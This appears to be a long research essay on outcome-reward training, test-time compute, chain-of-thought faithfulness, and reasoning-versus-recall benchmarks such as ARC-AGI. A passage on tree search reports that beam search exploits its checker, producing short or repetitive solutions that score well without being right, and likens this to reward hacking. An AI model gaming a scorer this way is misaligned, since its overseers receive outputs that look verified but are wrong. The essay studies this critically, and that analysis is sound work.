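Checking only the answer doesn't show whether the model used its chain of thought to find it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B.

Their first measure tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the chain of thought off after each token, forced the model to answer at that point, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the answer is as likely after the first few tokens as after the last, it was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning, and the score is close to zero. The second measure tests whether another reader could follow the reasoning. They deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another LLM, once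 with the question and once without. If the LLM gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was complete enough to follow without the question.

Outcome training improved accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17. By the end of training, the first measure was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a geometry task, the model learned to write out and use slopes and equations. In a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

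On tasks where both measures ended up low, models that learned to answer directly, with no chain of thought, improved about as much as models that used one. This suggests that the network could work out the answer within its layers and that the written reasoning didn't contribute. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The result is less surprising given what a model can do in a single forward pass. He and colleagues found that on cup problems with many moves, models still needed their chains of thought after outcome training, because one pass wasn't enough. If a model can solve a puzzle in one pass, rewarding the right answer doesn't train the model to use the steps it writes. Long proofs and large programs, like the long cup problems, probably take more than one pass.

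Yu and colleagues also found two ways to raise both measures. One was a small amount of training on good examples of reasoning before outcome training. The other was adding the measures to the reward, which didn't reduce accuracy. Good reasoning is therefore compatible with outcome training, but rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee it.

### What this means for the training claim

The evidence here supports the weak version of the training claim, that text prediction is not enough by itself, whether outcome training adds new abilities or only selects existing ones. Even if it only selects them, it turns a model that is right once in fifty attempts into one that is usually right. That matters a lot to anyone who has no checker to pick out the one good attempt, and for any long task in which one step depends on another.

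The strong version of the claim, that training shouldn't start with human text, is poorly supported. If outcome training only selects among methods of reasoning the model already has, then the model learned those methods from text, though Sutton says text can't provide them. If outcome training adds abilities, it builds on what the model learned from text. Either way, GRPO depends on occasional early successes, which the model gets by starting with human text.

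Sutton could reply that human text also holds these models back. Yue and colleagues come close to saying this. They suggest that the base model's habits make exploration possible but also confine it, because attempts that depart from those habits are usually nonsense and get no reward. They recommend better ways of exploring, and training in which a model acts in an environment over many turns, which is part of what Sutton wants. So far this is a reason to change the training that follows text prediction, but not to skip text prediction itself.

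Yuan and colleagues' nested functions are the best candidate so far for a problem that a network can learn to solve only through outcome training. But their experiment doesn't show that a larger model trained only on text would fail, and until someone shows that, the sceptics can't say the objective itself was the obstacle.

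## Spending more computation on each answer

With 256 attempts per problem, base models often produced a correct solution that they would rarely have found in a single attempt. But someone who doesn't know the answer needs a way to identify the correct solution among the attempts, or a way to make each attempt better. Developers use test-time computation for both. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls this computation parallel when attempts run independently and sequential when later work builds on earlier work, as in a long chain of thought.

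### A hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model answers a certain problem correctly in 5% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts is correct, called pass@100, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Probably about five of the 100 answers will be correct, but the user still has to choose one.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so like a low temperature, it removes scattered errors but not ones that many attempts share. If 5% of attempts are correct and the rest are spread evenly over 95 different wrong answers, the right answer gets five times as many votes as any other. But if one tempting mistake produces the same wrong answer in 20% of attempts, that answer is likely to win, and more attempts make this more certain. Voting also requires answers that a program can easily compare, such as numbers. It is harder to use for computer programs, because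 two correct ones may not have a line in common.

The alternative is a checker, which examines each attempt and accepts or rejects it. A perfect checker would turn the 99.4% chance into 99.4% accuracy. Suppose instead that the checker accepts a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is then:

0.05t / (0.05t + 0.95f)

If the checker accepts 90% of correct attempts, the results are:

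| Wrong attempts accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Harder problems need better checkers. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 8% of the time.

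Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found this gap in practice in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, while the accuracy of choosing an answer by voting or with a learned scoring model improved by at most about one percentage point, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Few of the correct answers seem to have been lucky guesses. When the researchers read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers on an easier test, over 90% were sound, so a better checker would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

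Programming problems come with better checkers. Another model in the study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. However, the same tests were used to check the attempts and determine the score, and a programmer with a new bug rarely has such tests in advance. About 11% of the bugs also had tests that gave inconsistent results, and tests for a separate set of programming contest problems rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

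### Revision and tree search

In revision, the model reads its earlier answers and writes a new one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) say in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that simply asking models of the time to correct themselves did little to improve their reasoning. The researchers therefore trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on series of wrong answers that ended in a right one. Its accuracy rose gradually from one revision to the next. But its training examples included only wrong earlier answers, and in use it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. So the researchers kept every version and chose among them with a vote or a checker.

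Tree search checks a solution while the model is still writing it, so the program can abandon a bad start after one step instead of finishing the whole attempt. In the variant called beam search, the model might write 16 possible first steps. A checker scores them, the program keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

Beam search needs a checker that can judge unfinished solutions. Snell and colleagues trained one by having the model finish solutions many times from a given step and estimating how often it reached the right answer. Beam search did better than choosing among complete answers when the number of attempts was small, but often did worse with more attempts, up to 256, because it found solutions that scored well without being right. Some ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one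 or two steps long. Exploiting the checker in this way resembles reward hacking, except that the model's weights don't change. A more elaborate search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Beam search helped on fairly hard questions, but no method helped much on the hardest. By matching the method to the difficulty, Snell and colleagues could do about as well as they did by choosing among independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the computation. However, the comparison doesn't count the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

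They also asked whether a developer should put extra computation into a larger model or into each answer from a smaller one. A model 14 times larger takes about 14 times as much computation to train and to run. If a model writes 0.16 tokens in use for every token it reads in training, their formula lets the smaller model use about 258 times its usual computation on each answer for the same total. If it writes 22 tokens for every training token, the smaller model can use only about 16 times its usual computation. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the larger one did better on the hardest questions or under heavy use.

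*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with one billion weights, using a well-chosen search method, beat a model with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. Again, the best method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

### Longer chains of thought

A model writing a longer chain of thought can notice and correct its own mistakes as it goes, so it needs no separate checker. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, charted the model's accuracy on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, against the computation used in training and at test time. In both charts, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied the computation by the same factor.

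On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring model chose among 1,000. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, averaged 12%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. These questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are limited to a few options.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system generated many candidate programs for each problem and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It didn't select among its candidates in that case, so only the contest's own judge checked which programs worked.

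Researchers can measure the effect of reasoning length by adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop, or by cutting it off and asking for an answer. Zhou, Ling and colleagues did this with two open models of 32 billion weights in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026). On 60 AIME problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On 198 GPQA questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. On a separate set of mathematics problems, extra tokens stopped helping after 1,000 to 1,500 for the easiest problems and after about 8,000 for the hardest.

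The researchers read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and dropped it. In one, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198.

The gains clearly flatten, but the evidence that accuracy then falls is weaker. The drop is about half a problem on the AIME and about five questions on GPQA. Some of the data is also inconsistent. From 1,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues count 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which would be a net gain of 111 correct answers on a test with 60 problems.

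Other researchers have combined methods to spend much more computation on each answer. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used outcome training on programming contests to improve an open model with 36 billion weights. Accuracy rose with the length of the model's chains of thought, but when the chains averaged 100,000 tokens, each training step took four hours on 256 processors. So they kept each chain shorter and ran 16 attempts in parallel, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising. The model checked its own programs, a skill it had learned in an earlier stage of outcome training.

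The system submitted one program per problem and succeeded as often as a perfect checker would have by choosing from 16 ordinary attempts. It also beat GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 456 hard problems. But it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen ordinary attempts of about 70,000 tokens each would use 1.1 million, so matching that success rate without a perfect checker took roughly seven times as many tokens.

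Parallel methods waste some of their computation. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) ran 64 attempts side by side on contest mathematics and found that, over time, the attempts increasingly repeated what others had already worked out. It proposes letting attempts share their findings as they run.

All these models are much weaker than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI tested in November 2026 (*Our latest work*). Longer reasoning may stop helping at a very different point for those two models.

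### The dispute over cost

A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning tokens with every answer. Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for long tasks, thinks this recurring cost will become a serious burden. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he reads OpenAI's charts as showing that 100 times more test-time computation raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more outcome training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, he estimates, matching the gain from 100 times more test-time computation takes about 10,000 times more outcome training. Companies could afford such increases because they started with very little outcome training. Once outcome training costs as much as the initial training on text, another large increase multiplies the total cost of training. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mostly from using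 more reasoning tokens per answer.

Later that year, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. The older o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the length at which it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

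Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that outcome training helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that the cost of any given ability soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Overall, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

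Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because it comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers, and because training methods have probably improved since. It concedes that its own trend may make small models trained to imitate larger ones look more capable than they are, since such models do well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle.

The two positions are compatible, because Ord mostly describes what an ability costs when it first appears, and Epoch AI describes how that cost changes afterwards. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but also that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. If an agent costs 100 times as much as a person when it first manages a job, the gap would close in two to three years at Epoch AI's rates. So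 the cost delays the use of each new ability but doesn't prevent it. The delay could grow if computing power runs short. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the best models more expensive even as cheaper ones catch up.

Finally, Ord argues that longer answers give a model more time, not more intelligence, and that developers may have lost the ability to turn computation into intelligence. But models are also improving without extra time. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models with no chain of thought and rated each question's difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to answer it. By this measure, the difficulty the models could handle doubled about every 437 days.

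### Reasoning or search

Some people see test-time computation as reasoning, and others see it as a search through what the model learned by imitation. The second description is right for repeated attempts, because no attempt uses the results of another. Such a search finds nothing if the model almost never produces a solution. Brown and colleagues gave eight older models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each programming contest problem, and none of them solved any.

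In a long chain of thought, each step can use the results of earlier ones, which in theory lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. In practice, chains also contain a good deal of search, as the model tries an approach, drops it and tries another. But people also do this when they reason, so the search doesn't settle whether the model is reasoning.

The o1 charts don't settle it either. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that brute-force sampling also produces a nearly straight line when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts takes about 100 attempts, and one that it solves once in 1,000 takes about 1,000. If a test has similar numbers of problems at each level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about as many new problems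 as the last. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says that OpenAI would have to show a steeper line or a higher ceiling on the same chart to demonstrate this.

A more direct test would measure how the computation needed grows with the number of steps that depend on one another. On the twenty-step problem that a base model solves about once in a million attempts, each added step would double the number of attempts needed. A model that detected and redid each wrong step would write about 40 steps, and each step added to the problem would increase that total by only two.

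Researchers could build new problems with an adjustable number of steps and answers too long to guess. A base model would make independent attempts, with a perfect checker to identify correct answers, while a reasoning model would get one long chain of thought and no checker. If the tokens needed to solve a problem grew exponentially with the number of steps for both models, the reasoning model would only be searching, though perhaps more efficiently. If only the reasoning model's tokens grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, it would be building on its own earlier results, which is what most people mean by reasoning.

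In *Think Fast*, tasks that take people ten times as long needed about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. That growth is far from exponential, which hints at the second pattern. But human time is only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps, and the study measured only tasks that models can do without writing anything down.

The experiment would also need to let the base model write its own long chain of reasoning. If the number of tokens it used also grew in proportion to the number of steps, then it had learned from human text to build on its own results, and outcome training only made it do so more often.

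## Tests designed to separate reasoning from recall

Since 2023, researchers have used puzzles of adjustable size to test whether LLMs reason or remember. Making a puzzle larger means that memorized answers are unlikely to help, while the method for solving it stays the same. For example, a model can answer 17 × 6 from memory if the product appeared often in its training data. Few documents contain the product of any particular pair of five-digit numbers, but a model that has learned the school method of multiplication should still be able to calculate it.

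It's hard to make a problem less familiar without also making it more difficult. A longer sum, for example, has more steps that can go wrong, and most people would fail at it too if they had to work in their heads. A drop in accuracy is evidence of recall only if the new problem is no harder in other ways.

### Longer sums and reworded problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but only about 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when trained to write out the working. Models did better on a problem when their training data contained the same combinations of intermediate steps. The researchers concluded that the models were matching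 pieces of calculations from their training data rather than applying a general method.

The architecture doesn't impose that limit, though it may well hold for those models. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The network then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while with ordinary training it couldn't get past four digits.

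For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular test into templates, then made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers but the same number of steps. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, as they would if they had memorised some of the answers, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than a percentage point.

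The researchers also pointed out that some models' accuracy differed by roughly 12 to 15 points between their best and worst sets of 100 questions. These gaps are weak evidence, because luck alone could produce them across 50 sets. At 80% accuracy, the typical chance error on 100 questions is four points.

One study added irrelevant remarks to school math problems. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Remarks like this lowered one small model's accuracy by 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5. A system that understood the problem should ignore the size of the kiwis. But the study didn't test people, who might also assume that the remark mattered because school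 problems rarely contain useless facts.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could gradually increase. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

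On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds solved none of the largest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed with ten. The models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles grew, but near the size at which they failed, they wrote shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left.

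Alex Lawsen, a researcher at a grantmaking organisation, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models ran out of room because they had to write out every move, and that the Apple team had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve puzzles that had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also reported that models could handle 15 disks when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

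The objection about room works only for the largest towers. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens and that the model makes one error per 1,000 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens would run out of room at 13 disks, not at ten. But even if it reasoned equally well about every move, its share of perfect answers would still fall sharply between eight and 13 disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

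The Apple team's best reply is that accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when they gave the models the algorithm, although following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. I think this shows that the models were unreliable at long, repetitive work, which is a real weakness, but it counts against the idea that they failed because they couldn't work out what to do. They probably knew the algorithm already, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, which also makes it an odd choice for a test meant to exclude recall.

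River Crossing separates reasoning from recall better than Tower of Hanoi does. "The Illusion of Thinking" reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the 31 moves that solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but not the 11 moves that get three pairs of people across the river. The paper suggests that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing the next move and River Crossing doesn't, which could also explain the difference.

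In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages, so the length of the answer doesn't fully explain their difficulty.

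Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues described solving a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their program gave an LLM the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The LLM, a small model without outcome training, needed outside software to split up the work but not a new architecture.

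### What an ARC task involves

Chollet's ARC puzzles make it harder to rely on recall by changing the rule from one task to the next. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, usually two to six, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) lists some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them or removing everything except the largest shape. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares, so a solver has almost no chance of guessing the answer.

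There are three versions:

- ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, tests whether a system can infer a new rule from a few examples.
- ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which often combine or depend on context.
- ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find them out by acting.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, checks that people can solve them. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task and at least two of them solved it, though a typical person may not solve every task.

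Scores can be compared only if they come from the same set of tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks and practise on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which has to pass through the companies' servers. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set, with limited computing power.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

LLMs did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet says scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said this showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". (OpenAI had included the public training tasks in o3's training.)

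| Test | System | Date | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects, competition winner | 2024 | Private | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, lower computation | December 2024 | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, higher computation | December 2024 | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 2025 | Private | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Semi-private | 37.6% |
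| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system | December 2025 | Semi-private | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, competition winner | December 2026 | Private | 91.25% |

Poetiq, a small company, used an existing LLM in what ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly gets feedback on a candidate solution and asks the model to improve it. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, both earlier versions of the benchmark were "effectively saturated", according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

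A model can gain an advantage on hidden tasks without having seen any of them. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the knowledge covered in training still limited frontier models' reasoning, and that this creates new kinds of contamination. For example, ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its chain of thought, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had probably seen many ARC puzzles. It still had to find each new rule, but it was familiar with the format and the typical elements of the rules.

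### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need on their first try. A system therefore has to learn the game quickly to score 100%, and may score low even on levels it completes.

The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examined 160 of their games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, one recurring error was to mistake a new game for a familiar one from the training data, so recall hindered the models.

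But the scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticized the official harness for discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model then had to work out much of the game again on its next move.

OpenAI turned on two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's chain of thought from one move to the next. Compaction summarizes old parts of the record when the context gets too long, instead of cutting them off. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

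OpenAI compared this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score came from the semi-private games, where Sol's official score was 7.8%. In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them and the cost (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

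By September, ARC Prize was reporting results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning record and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
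| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model on the same games. The higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. On these games, keeping earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

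TNW admits that it, like many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in about two months.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, because the harness treats them alike. The adapter seems fairer for testing whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning between moves. However, outsiders can't read the record the adapter keeps.

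Scores from specially built harnesses deserve more suspicion. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They reported 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But they ran the test themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance, and when the score on a game was below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. High scores on known games may not carry over to others. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that one hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on another.

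ARC Prize published the latest results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the frontier scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### How the 2026 competition entries work

The ARC-AGI competition is a cleaner test of new methods than frontier models' scores, because entrants must publish their systems and run them offline on private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs, a research company, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Fields Model finished about 1.4 points behind. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. These methods had been improving for several years, mostly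 in systems built around ordinary transformers.

Programs usually adapt during the test by training a network on the puzzle's own examples. If a puzzle comes with three examples, the program hides one, trains the network to produce it from the other two, and repeats this with each example in turn. It can make more training examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours. Then it applies the adjusted network to the real question. ARC Prize gave a 2024 prize to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, which used this method.

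Some researchers skip the initial training on text. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and learns from the examples in both the training and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It trained in an hour and a half and solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's transformer, with 75 million weights, reached about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers made a modest change to the architecture so that the way the network records positions preserved the layout of the grids. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Small recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, have also done well for their size.

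Another approach is program search, in which the system writes many candidate programs, runs each one on the examples, and keeps those that reproduce all of them. The examples in each ARC puzzle therefore provide a fairly good check on a program. A program can fit the examples and still be wrong about the new grid, but this is unlikely to happen by luck when the rules are complicated.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a search program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC, the previous year's winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The search solved some puzzles that the network couldn't. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, the best paper of the 2024 competition, similarly found that networks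 that write programs and networks that predict the answer directly solve different puzzles.

In ARC-AGI-3, systems can check a program against the record of the game. ARC Prize awarded an interim prize in June to a Tufa Labs system in which a small open model wrote and ran Python code. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 best paper prize with a related approach, in which a model could use code to search a complete history of its observations and actions.

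The published methods suggest that code and training during the test mattered more than changes in architecture. It is harder to say how much each contributed to the jump from 24% to 91%, because entrants could also start from better open models than a year earlier.

### What passing or failing shows

A failure on one of these tests can have little to do with reasoning. The six-pair River Crossing puzzle that models failed had no solution, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without any change to its weights. Before attributing a failure to the model, evaluators should check that the puzzle is solvable, that the answer fits within the model's output limit, and that the software isn't deleting the model's work.

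Passing a test with hidden tasks and new rules is strong evidence against pure recall. Astra can't have memorised the solution to a game it had never seen. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it didn't win by trying everything. But ARC Prize builds its games from a small set of basic ideas about objects, space and numbers. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games, and a new game would then be much less novel for the model than for a person.

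Passing such a test also doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent. Cognizant's small transformer solved three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about the same share as o3 solved on the semi-private set, but it can't do anything else. Vakde says every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The test requires combining these concepts in new ways, which a specialised system can learn to do.

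The oldest result is the most useful for the training claim. GPT-4o, which had no outcome training, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while o3 scored 75.7%. This supports the weak version well, although o3 also used far more test-time computation and had been trained on the public tasks. For short games, Astra's scores are evidence against the learning claim, because it learned the rules while its weights stayed fixed. The weights do change in most of the competition systems that train during the test.

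In June 2025, Marcus welcomed *The Illusion of Thinking* as support for his old argument that neural networks break down outside their training data. A month later, he argued that the success of reasoning models that run code vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with explicit rules and symbols. The competition also fits this view quite well, but in most of the competing systems, a neural network writes the programs. ARC Prize also observed Astra turning the games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them, which suggests that a network can produce much of the symbolic machinery itself.

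Chollet still holds his view of intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was efficient in the number of moves it made, but that count leaves out its training experience, which Chollet's definition includes. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

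## Solutions to open problems in mathematics

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a model can't have memorised it, whereas ARC Prize knows how to win every game it sets. Parts of the answer may already be published. A proof might combine a result from one paper with a technique from another field, but people don't consider this copying when a mathematician does it.

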